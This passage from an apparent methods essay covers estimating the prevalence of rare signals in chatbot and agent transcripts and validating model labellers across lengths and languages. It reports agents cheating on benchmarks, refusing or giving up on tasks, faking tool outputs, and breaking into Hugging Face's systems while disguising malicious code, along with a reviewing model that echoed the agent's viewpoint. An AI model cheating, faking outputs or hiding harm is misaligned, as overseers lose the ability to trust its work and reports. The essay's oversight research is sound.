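Here N_b is the number of items in band b, N is the number in the corpus, and π̂_b is the share of the sample from that band in which people found the signal. The table in the previous section was a simple version with two bands, flagged and unflagged messages. This invented example has four bands.

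| Score | Messages | Read | With the signal | Estimate for the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 1,000 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 700 |
| 5–8 | 9,000 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 450 |
| 1–4 | 90,000 | 600 | 3 (0.5%) | 450 |
| 0 | 900,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 163 | 1,600 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,600 in a million, or 0.16%. A simple random sample of 2,000 messages would have contained only about three with the signal.

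The weak point is the bottom band. Finding no cases in 800 messages is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4%, by the rule of three from the triage section. That would add nearly 3,400 messages and triple the total. Reading more of the top band would barely change the uncertainty, since it contains only one message in 1,000. For the most precise total, the number of messages read from each band should be roughly proportional to

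N_b × √(π_b(1 − π_b))

where π_b is the true rate in the band. The analyst doesn't know these rates in advance, but can estimate them from a small first round of reading.

The human labels must also come from the corpus being measured. If suicidal statements became twice as common next month, a larger share of the messages that score 5–8 would be real cases, and this month's figure of 5% would be too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction handles such a change as long as recall and specificity stay the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the human labels come from an older dataset. For a one-off study of a rare signal, I would use score bands.

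### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the labeller's average over the whole corpus and adds a correction that people have measured on a random sample. With 1 for "signal present" and 0 for "signal absent", the estimate is

π̂ = (average machine label in the corpus) + (average of human label minus machine label in the sample)

Suppose Moore and colleagues' 280 messages were a random sample from a large corpus in which the model flagged 20%. Each of the 6 misses counts as +1 and each of the 30 false flags as −1, so the correction is −24/280, or −8.6 percentage points. This lowers the estimate from 20% to 11.4%.

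This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the model is, provided that the sample is random and the raters' labels are correct. It can still be imprecise, because the model's errors add noise. Here the model makes many errors, and the margin of error is about 4.1 percentage points either way, compared with 3.3 for the raters' labels alone.

A refinement known as PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the machine labels less weight when they are poor. Fiedler writes it as

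π̂ = (human average in the sample) + λ × (machine average in the corpus − machine average in the sample)

If λ is 0, the machine labels have no effect, and if λ is 1, the estimate is the same as in the original method. The analyst chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For yes-or-no labels and a large corpus, the best λ is the share of flagged items with the signal minus the share of unflagged items with it. In the example, that is 19/49 − 6/231, or 0.36, so the estimate is 8.9% + 0.36 × 2.5%, or 9.8%. Weighting flagged and unflagged messages as two bands gives exactly the same answer.

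The margin of error falls to 2.9 points, about what 365 human labels would achieve on their own. Labelling the entire corpus by machine is therefore worth only 85 extra human labels here. In general, n human labels become worth about

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine labels. It is 0.48 in this example. If it were 0.9, the 280 human labels would be worth almost 1,500, so the benefit depends heavily on how good the labeller is.

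In Fiedler's simulations, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when J was low. Sharing one set of error rates between models gave intervals that missed the true value much more often.

### Machine labels in a regression

Researchers also use labels to study associations. Moore and colleagues used a regression to predict how many more messages would follow each message in a conversation, based on whether the model had flagged that message for a given signal and controlling for the message's position. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

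Labelling errors can shrink a real difference or create a false one, as with the experiment on users' expectations in the previous section. If the errors are unrelated to a conversation's length, they shrink the true difference between flagged and unflagged messages by the same factor as the best λ above. With the pooled error rates from the random messages, 36% of the true difference would remain, so the true relationship would be considerably stronger than the measured one.

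Role-play could create a false relationship between conversation length and romantic interest, because the model had trouble recognising role-play and people who write fiction with a chatbot may have long conversations for that reason alone. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 messages from long conversations and 1,000 from short ones, and 100 messages in each group sincerely express romantic interest. A labeller correctly flags 80 of the 100 in each group, but it also wrongly flags 180 lines of fictional dialogue in the long conversations and 18 in the short ones.

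| | Long conversations | Short conversations | Share from long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly romantic | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Flagged | 260 | 98 | 73% |
| Not flagged | 740 | 902 | 45% |

Romance is unrelated to conversation length in this corpus, yet flagged messages come from long conversations far more often than unflagged ones do. With hundreds of thousands of messages, this difference would be highly statistically significant. Moore and colleagues' error bars account for differences between participants but not for labelling errors, so they can't rule out a false association like this one.

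I don't know whether this happened in their study, and romantic interest may well be associated with longer conversations. A good check would be to have people label a random sample of messages, then run the regression on it twice, once with the human labels and once with the machine's. The analyst can then add the difference in coefficients (human minus machine) to the coefficient from the full corpus. This applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference to a relationship instead of a rate.

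### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

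OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates, says they "may change materially", and explains that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them. It adds in a footnote that catching a useful share of these conversations means tolerating some false positives, much as an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. However, OpenAI doesn't report recall, specificity or a confidence interval in the post, or say whether the figures are raw flagged shares or corrected ones.

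If 0.07% is a raw share, a labeller with a specificity of 99.93% for users would produce it even if nobody had psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. A false-flag rate of 0.05% would account for 400,000 of them. Missed cases lower the raw share, and a labeller that catches half of the real cases would miss as many affected people as it finds.

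The two columns give a rough clue that the flags are not just random errors. Suppose an average user sends 20 messages a week. If the flags for psychosis or mania fell on 0.01% of messages at random, they would reach nearly 0.2% of users. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so the flags seem to be concentrated in fewer people. We would expect this pattern if the cases were real, but also if some of those people were writing novels about psychosis.

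OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in recent traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and about 80% for emotional reliance. These figures compare two versions of a model, so they depend on whether the labeller makes the same errors on both. If the new version words its replies more like the examples in the rubric, the labeller could miss more of its bad replies, which would overstate the improvement.

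### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with Claude could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

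The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", which includes a chatbot confirming a user's delusions or making up information. The model found it in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It also found signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations.

The researchers give 95% confidence intervals, but these account only for sampling error. For the estimated rate of severe reality distortion, 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, the interval is about 0.072% to 0.080%. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem. If it kept 90% of those with severe reality distortion and the system made no other errors, the true rate would be 0.084%, which is outside the interval. If the system also wrongly rated 0.04% of the other conversations as severe, the true rate would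 be 0.040%.

The validation is too small to decide between these figures. One person rated English conversations from users who had submitted feedback, giving 350 ratings across seven scales. An average of 50 ratings per scale is too few to measure a false-flag rate of 0.04%, which is one error in 2,500. The researchers included extra conversations that the model had rated severe, which helps to check the serious cases but makes the sample less like ordinary traffic.

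More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a success. Suppose 0.05% of conversations are truly severe and 0.5% are moderate. If the model rates one in 20 of the moderate ones as severe, these errors inflate the estimated severe rate by half.

One of the study's results shows that false flags can be common. The researchers grouped 539 conversations that the model had flagged because the user seemed to treat Claude as an authority. In the second largest group, the roles were reversed, and users demanded that Claude call them "Master".

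Sharma and colleagues say that their classifiers sometimes get conversations wrong and that their results are not high-precision estimates. They found signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower bound, since people may never return to the chat to describe what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figure is a lower bound only if false flags don't outnumber them.

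I put more trust in the large differences between topics. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development. A false-flag rate of 0.04% can't explain a gap of seven percentage points. The labeller might well make more mistakes about relationships than about code, but it would have to wrongly flag about 7% of relationship conversations to produce the whole gap.

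Changes over time are harder to interpret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions with user feedback, the researchers found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. They suggest that the users who give feedback may have changed, or that people became more willing to confide in Claude. Anthropic had also just released new models, and if the labeller flags their writing style more readily, part of the rise could be labelling error. Having people label random samples from before and after June would help settle this.

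## Why are long and technical transcripts harder to review?

The corrections in the previous section depend on people labeling each item correctly after reading it. That is a fair assumption for a short chat about dinner, but a risky one for a conversation that lasts for weeks or consists largely of computer commands. In a long transcript, what reviewers are looking for may show only in how the conversation develops, not in any single message. Readers of a technical transcript may see the decisive line and still be unable to tell whether the step is correct or whether the rules permit it. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was both long and technical. It ran to more than a million words, and only someone who knew the mathematics could judge the supposed discovery.

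### Evidence that lies far apart

Suppose a user mentions his sister three times in six weeks. In week one he writes that she thinks his theory is fun, in week three that she keeps telling him to go to bed, and in week six that he no longer talks to her about the theory. None of these messages is alarming by itself, but together they suggest that the theory is cutting him off from his family.

A labeller that classifies each message using only a few nearby ones can't make this connection. Moore and colleagues gave their labeller each message and the three before it, while their 19 donors averaged about 20,600 messages each. Four messages can't show that someone has slowly withdrawn from other people, though they are often enough to recognise a declaration of love.

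Larger windows help up to a point. If an analyst cuts a transcript into chunks of w messages, and two pieces of evidence are d messages apart, the chance that both fall in the same chunk is

1 − d/w

as long as d is smaller than w. Otherwise it is zero. The analyst can improve the odds by letting the chunks overlap. If a new chunk starts every s messages, the chance becomes (w − d)/s, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for chunks of 500 messages.

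| Distance between the two pieces | No overlap | Chunks overlap by half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 messages | 90% | 100% |
| 250 messages | 50% | 100% |
| 400 messages | 20% | 40% |
| 500 messages or more | 0% | 0% |

Overlapping the chunks by half roughly doubles the work, because the labeller processes almost every message twice. It also wouldn't put the user's first and last remarks about his sister in the same chunk. If he sends 50 messages a day, those remarks are about 1,750 messages apart, and each chunk holds only 500.

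### Summaries of summaries

A common way around this is to have a model summarise each chunk and then judge the summaries together, though a very long history may require summaries of the summaries as well. The model has to choose what to keep from the first week without knowing which details will matter by the sixth. For example, "The user discussed his theory and mentioned family support" is an accurate summary of the first week, but a slightly shorter one would omit the family support.

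If each layer of summary keeps a given detail with probability q, the detail survives k layers with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.9 and two layers, that is 81%. A reviewer needs at least two details to notice a change, and if they survive independently, the chance of keeping both is 66%. For passing remarks that a summary keeps only half the time, the chance is 25% for one remark and 6% for both.

It is usually better to extract the same few facts from every week and keep the user's own words.

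| Week | Messages a day | Sent between midnight and 5 a.m. | What he writes about his sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2% | "She thinks it's a fun idea" |
| 3 | 45 | 15% | "She keeps telling me to go to bed" |
| 6 | 110 | 40% | "I don't talk to her about it any more" |

A simple program can fill in the second and third columns from the message timestamps. A language model has to find the quotations, but a reader can look each one up in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues note that reading about five turns on either side of a passage can be more useful than reading the whole transcript, and the table shows which passages to read.

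Someone has to choose the table's columns in advance, so a table about sleep and relatives would not show that a user was gradually spending his savings. Reviewers also have to rule out innocent explanations, since a user who starts working night shifts would have much the same numbers in the second and third columns.

### Does accuracy fall as transcripts get longer?

Many current models can process a long transcript whole, without splitting or summarizing it. However, language models tend to be worse at finding something in the middle of a long text than at its beginning or end, an effect called "lost in the middle". Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend breaking up long transcripts, and they list the effect of length on a labeller's reliability as an open question. They also suggest that people save time by reading only the start and end of some transcripts. An analyst who does this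 and also has a model process transcripts whole will examine the middle least.

In a 2025 case study of agent transcripts, UK AISI researchers first had a model label each transcript as a whole, then switched to labelling one message at a time because the results were more reliable, though they don't say by how much. The drawback of labelling each message is that false flags add up over hundreds of messages.

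*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors of artificial agent sessions that ranged from 2 to 64 turns, with unrelated work surrounding the relevant step. In the part of the test where the monitors had enough information to do well, two of the seven were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their scores on short sessions did not predict.

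The average over all seven models declined smoothly as the sessions grew longer, but no individual model followed that pattern. For example, if five monitors stay at 98% while two fall to 52%, the average is 85%, well below the five and well above the two. An analyst therefore has to test the specific model they plan to use, at the transcript lengths that occur in the corpus. Even 64 turns is short for an agent, since most of the transcripts in UK AISI's case study contained between 100 and 800 messages.

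Such a test is slow if people have to supply the labels. At 238 words a minute, reading 100 transcripts of 10,000 words takes 70 hours, so it is very tempting to validate on short ones. A quicker option is to plant a known passage at the start, middle or end of transcripts of different lengths and count how often the labeller finds it. This only measures whether the labeller can find a single passage, and a planted one may stand out more than a real one would. To test whether the labeller would detect the user's gradual withdrawal from his sister, somebody still has to read some long histories in full.

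One very long transcript can distort a statistic for a whole collection, even if every label is right. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents on tasks with checkable answers and had a model classify each step by type, such as reasoning or tool use. In one group of 75 incorrect attempts, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but all of it came from a single, very long attempt. When the researchers calculated the share of tool use in each attempt and averaged those shares, the figure fell to 1.3%.

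Both figures are correct, but the first describes a typical step and the second an average attempt. The same choice arises in chatbot studies. If one user sends half of the messages, a finding that 30% of messages contain flattery may mostly describe that user's conversations.

### 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks

UK AISI's case study shows how much people can learn from technical transcripts without following the technical work. The researchers tested nine models on 71 private hacking tasks, and each model made 10 attempts at each task. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The researchers wanted to know whether the models' success rates reflected their abilities or something else had gone wrong.

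They began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noting anything odd. They then used the simplest methods they could to check how common the oddities were. Plotting the number of messages in each transcript was enough to reveal the worst problem. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the researchers call B4, had around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

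B4 typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judged only by its success rate, B4 would seem worse at hacking than it may really be. Reviewers can see the mistake without understanding hacking, but they have to open the transcripts.

A keyword search found "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. It also found a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's transcripts.

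Other models gave up gradually. For ten tasks that no model solved, the researchers plotted message length and tool use against position in the transcript. Three of the models became more likely to write long messages as the attempt went on, and these messages tended to coincide with fewer tool calls. A single message asking for more information could be sensible, but a long run of them with no commands in between shows that the agent has stopped working on the task. Here the change over time was visible in message length and the number of tool calls, both of which a program can count.

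The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, check individual messages in some of the transcripts, from both solved and unsolved tasks, for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". Checking 90 failed attempts, 10 from each model, cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost about £2,100. The true cost is probably lower, because the failed attempts were mostly longer than the successful ones.

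For three of the models, between 20% and 60% of the messages on unsolved tasks contained a sign of giving up. These percentages are less trustworthy than the keyword counts because the researchers only spot-checked the labeller's answers, and they say that a statistical test would have been better. The labeller was also given one message at a time, without the output of the agent's tools, so it could record that an agent had called a task unsolvable but not whether the agent was right.

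### Judging a step the reader cannot follow

Reviewers need information from outside the transcript to decide whether the agent was right. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplies this information in a system described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models review each transcript for cheating, and they receive a rubric with examples, the agent's score and the intended solution to the task.

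Each reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any kind of cheating it finds, along with a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported the cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

CAISI found that supplying the intended solution made the system more reliable at identifying shortcuts. An agent that solves a puzzle in an unexpected way may have been clever or may have found the answer somewhere, and a reviewer who doesn't know the usual method can't tell where the agent departed from it. Having the solution would also help human reviewers, since even someone with no training in cryptography can notice when the official solution takes 40 steps and the agent needed three.

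The transcript also may not show whether a step was permitted. CAISI's definition of cheating can include actions that the task's instructions don't forbid. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests it examined, agents have to repair bugs in real software that programmers have since fixed, so an agent can download a newer version and copy the repair. Even if the instructions don't forbid this, the score then measures the ability to look things up. To a reviewer who doesn't know what the test is for, the download will look like ordinary research.

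CAISI reports that agents cheated to solve the task in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, it found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from the nine other models it tested. If these four cases make up 0.3% of the Cybench logs, there were about 1,300 logs in total.

It seems unlikely that all four flags were mistakes. Four transcripts take little time to check, and in the published example GPT-5 fetches an online guide to the challenge and submits the answer it contains. But reviewers with a false-flag rate of 0.3% could have raised all four by mistake, and CAISI doesn't say in its description of the tool how many of the flags people checked or confirmed. The number of missed cases is much harder to judge.

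The averaging rule could explain some misses. If one reviewer finds a decisive passage and gives a confidence of 10, while the other two overlook it and give 2, the average is 4.7 and the case falls below the threshold. As with human readers, checking the passage is safer than relying on the average.

Subtle cheating is probably the larger gap. In 2025, Neev Parikh and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, another organisation that tests AI models, published MALT, a collection of agent transcripts containing behaviour that could invalidate a test. Dubois and colleagues cite it as evidence that current labellers look more promising for explicit signs of cheating than for implicit ones. If an agent copies an answer without writing something like "I'll just copy the answer", the reviewer has to understand its commands to notice the cheating.

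Zhou and colleagues had a model label why agents had failed in 2,857 incorrect attempts, using 17 error codes such as getting stuck in a loop or running out of budget. Two people labelled 42 transcripts as a check. They agreed with each other on 86.8% of the labels, and the model agreed with them on 88.0% on average.

This comparison is fairer than most of those in the section on validation because it compares the model with each person instead of with a majority. But most codes don't apply to most attempts, so much of the agreement comes from raters leaving the same code blank. If each rater applied a typical code to 15% of attempts, chance agreement would be 74.5%, and kappa would be about 0.48 between the two people and 0.53 between the model and a person. The model seems to agree with a person about as well as a second person does, but people are not very consistent on this task.

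The task was also easier than the one many reviewers face, because the benchmark had already marked the answers as wrong and neither the model nor the people had to discover that an attempt had failed. Without that information, a failed attempt can look convincing. Zhou and colleagues found that one system ran several checks in a row both when its final answer was right and when it was wrong. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to look at what each check found and how the agent used the result. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics can judge only whether the checking looks careful.

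### Reading the Hugging Face record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a frank account of how they read the record.

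Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, one person would need about 105 hours to read a single transcript, and 68 people would need a year to read them all. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for a model to read everything once in under seven minutes. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

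They therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It read all the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as attempts to deceive people. For each section of a transcript, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, searched the transcripts for more detail and wrote reports.

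The investigators read many of the messages, as well as passages from many transcripts. The model picked most of these passages, OpenAI's staff suggested some, and others were chosen at random. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

The result was a layered summary like the one described above, with people at the top. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had too little time to use the final analysis much. Spot-checking was also hard, because a message or line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. METR says the investigators had to defer to the model "to a substantial extent".

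The investigators did catch some of the model's errors. One instance left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model's summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. When an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless description, the summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second instance to look again, and it replied that the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

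As that exchange shows, a second reading by the same model is a weak check because both instances are likely to share the same blind spots. There was also a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that the investigators would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have been a useful second reader.

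An early search for deception missed one of the most important findings, which was that some agents had faked the output of their own tools. The investigators came across examples in follow-up work and added a search for this behaviour, which led them to at least 96 cases. More than 7% of the transcripts contain some faked output. As with refusals and emotional language, a labeller with a broad definition missed cases that one with a specific definition could find.

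The discovery also weakens the assumption in most technical review that a tool's output reliably records what the computer did. The fakes that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but according to the report, a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. A reviewer who suspects one would need a separate record that the agent could not alter.

The investigators tested other parts of their work more rigorously. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from points where an agent had seen the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate, and one estimate was about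 nine hours off.

The investigators also checked whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had initially given them about 285, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and tried to find who had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

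OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, the model looked for the agent that wrote each of 100 random messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six, and failed on one. METR concludes that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95% of the messages. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of just under 95%.

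Some of the transcripts were incomplete, so METR's estimate of the share of activity they captured is lower, at a bit over 90%. A sample of 100 was enough to check whether a large part of the record was missing, but not whether the missing part contained a rare and important event.

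## What is misread across languages and cultures?

Reviewers may not notice that they have misread a chat in an unfamiliar language or dialect, because the wrong reading often makes sense. In Indian English, "I passed out in 2019" usually means that the writer graduated that year. A reviewer in London may record that the writer fainted, and nothing else in the transcript will look odd.

### How a message changes meaning

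People often talk about suicide in euphemisms. One common Chinese word for it, *qingsheng*, combines the characters for "light" and "life", so a reviewer reading a word-for-word translation might see only that the user "takes life lightly". Conversely, a crude labeller for mentions of death would wrongly flag Chinese speakers who say that something made them "laugh to death".

Idioms of distress describe emotional suffering in a culture's own terms, which may not match those in a clinical rubric. In Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, people use *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much", for what a doctor might call anxiety or depression. A labeller that looks for hopelessness or loss of interest could easily mistake this for a remark about a busy mind.

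Many users mix languages in one message, or write one language in the alphabet of another. Someone might type "yaar I'm so tired, sab khatam karna hai", which is partly Hindi in Latin letters. An English keyword search would match only the part about being tired, and a search in Hindi script would match nothing. Automatic language detection is also unreliable on such text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that their detector is known to misidentify Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters, so for three of their four countries they recorded only whether a conversation was in English. A company that assigns transcripts to readers by detected language could send a message like this to someone who can't read it.

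Even when the language is clear, reviewers can misread a transcript if they don't know the local institutions it refers to. Many Kenyans pay for things by dialling a short code on their phones. If a chatbot writes a script in which a stranger dictates such a code to a customer, a Kenyan reviewer will probably suspect fraud, while a reviewer who has never used one may see only a string of digits.

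### Working from a translation

A translator often has to choose one meaning, and the reviewer never sees the others. The Hindi words in the message above can mean "I have to finish everything", as a student might say the night before an exam, or "I want to end it all". If the translation gives only the first meaning, even a careful reviewer will see no reason to worry. Translation can also hide changes in tone. Korean has different verb endings for formal and familiar speech, and a user who switches from one to the other may be growing attached to the chatbot or angry with it. The English translation may not show the switch.

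In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, one of the two researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels, reading those in Urdu and Portuguese in English translation. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the researcher's and the model's labels for the conversation's purpose (work, coursework or personal use) and the user's intent (asking, delegating a task or expressing something).

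| Country | Conversations | Kappa for purpose | Kappa for intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 47 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Pakistan | 48 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Brazil | 50 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Nigeria | 49 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Nigeria has the lowest agreement on both purpose and intent, although most of its conversations are in English. If translation were the main source of disagreement, its agreement should be the highest. Brazil, whose conversations are mostly in Portuguese, has the highest agreement on intent. But with about 50 conversations per country, the margin of error is about ±0.15 for purpose and ±0.25 for intent, so chance could explain these gaps.

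A test like this can't measure what the translations lost, because it treats the researcher's labels of the translations as correct. If a translation turned a desperate message into a remark about homework, the test would count a correct label of the original as an error and accept a label that repeated the translation's mistake. Measuring the loss would require fluent speakers to label the originals and someone else to label the translations.

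Purpose is probably easier to recognise than intent after translation, since a request for help with an essay is recognisable in any language. The model had particular trouble with expression. It identified 78% of the conversations that the researcher considered mainly expressive, but the researcher agreed with only 35% of the conversations it labelled that way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain that many users disclose something personal in order to ask a question about it, such as listing their symptoms before asking what a new medicine does. That ambiguity exists in every language, so the low precision is not evidence of a translation problem.

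### What a local reader knows

Sometimes a reader needs to know the setting as well as the language. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. They had one of Alibaba's language models rate each customer's first message from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe negative emotion). Two trained research assistants rated 500 of these messages without seeing the model's ratings and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model matched their rating on 91% of the messages (kappa 0.84).

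In one published disagreement between the model and the assistants, a customer asked, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" Red envelopes traditionally hold gifts of money, and the customer was asking about a promotion of that name. The model rated the message neutral, but the assistants gave it a 2 because they knew that customers who ask about a promotion that doesn't work are usually a little frustrated. In another case, a customer asked why a payment function had worked for a first order but not for later ones. The model gave this message a 2, but the assistants recognised it as a neutral, factual question.

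The published instructions make these cases less clear-cut. They give "Why can't I use this coupon?" as an example of a 2, so the model misjudged the red envelopes despite having a nearly identical example. Wang and colleagues think the polite "Hello" misled it, which would be a failure to read tone rather than a gap in cultural knowledge. The instructions also list "Why can I not order?" as a 2, so the model arguably followed the rubric when it rated the payment question.

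The instructions require the model to judge only from the text and not to speculate about anything outside the dialogue. This helps prevent invented evidence, but it also rules out the background knowledge that the assistants used. It is better to write that knowledge into the rubric than to let the model guess. For example, the rubric could explain what a question about red envelopes usually means. Someone with local experience has to supply these notes and update them as promotions and slang change.

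Missing mild frustration can matter while a chat is still going on, even if rating one chat wrong by a point on a five-point scale hardly affects an average over thousands. In Alibaba's experiment, an AI agent handled some of the chats, and a monitoring program called in a human worker when it detected frustration. Customers rated these chats 0.93 points lower, out of five, than similar chats that people had handled throughout. When workers took over on their own judgement, ratings were 0.52 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing, because the program tended to react only after frustration had built up. The workers may also have chosen chats that were easier to rescue, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were better at noticing frustration.

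### Model judges in nine languages

The most direct comparison of languages comes from tests of AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by government AI institutes and offices from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and France. They translated 156 English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The tasks tested whether an agent would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as an instruction hidden in a file.

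Two agents attempted every task, producing 312 transcripts per language. Two language models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people from the participating institutes labelled the same transcripts. The developer of the larger judge says it is multilingual but doesn't list its languages. The developer of the smaller one says it supports only English.

The larger judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15–36% of transcripts, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23–41%. The rates were generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The teams' separate accounts of each language give more detail.

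| Language | Larger judge, fraud | Larger judge, leaks | Smaller judge, fraud | Smaller judge, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Swahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

Both judges disagreed with people on 35–40% of Telugu transcripts. On Farsi transcripts, the larger judge disagreed with people 22% of the time and the smaller one 27%.

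The Mandarin figures are well above the overall ranges, and so are the smaller judge's figures for Hindi. The Mandarin team may have counted transcripts differently. People could mark a transcript as impossible to assess, for instance after a technical failure, but the judges could not. The overall rates leave these transcripts out, while the Mandarin team gives them as one reason for its high rate on leaks. If 20% of transcripts were impossible to assess and counted as disagreements, a 30% disagreement rate on the rest would be reported as 44%, so it is unclear whether the judges really did worse in Mandarin than in Swahili.

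Both judges disagreed with people on the Swahili transcripts more often than a program that failed every transcript would have. People passed about 35% of these transcripts, so such a program would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. The larger judge disagreed on 38% and the smaller one on 42%. In English, where people passed about 40%, the larger judge disagreed on only 16%. A single Swahili verdict from either judge therefore deserves little confidence.

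### Is the language to blame?

The judges may have done worse in some languages partly because the agents' behaviour there was harder to judge. On fraud tasks in Swahili, the larger judge disagreed with people on 19.5% of the larger agent's transcripts but 40.3% of the smaller agent's. The smaller agent often asked for more information instead of refusing, which left its intentions unclear.

The same problem appears in Telugu, where the larger agent carried out only part of the harmful activity in 36% of the fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English. Some tasks failed because the test designers had written people's names in Telugu script and the agent converted them back to Latin letters, so its tools found no match. Partly completed tasks were a common source of disagreement throughout the exercise. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for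 starting, but a judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete.

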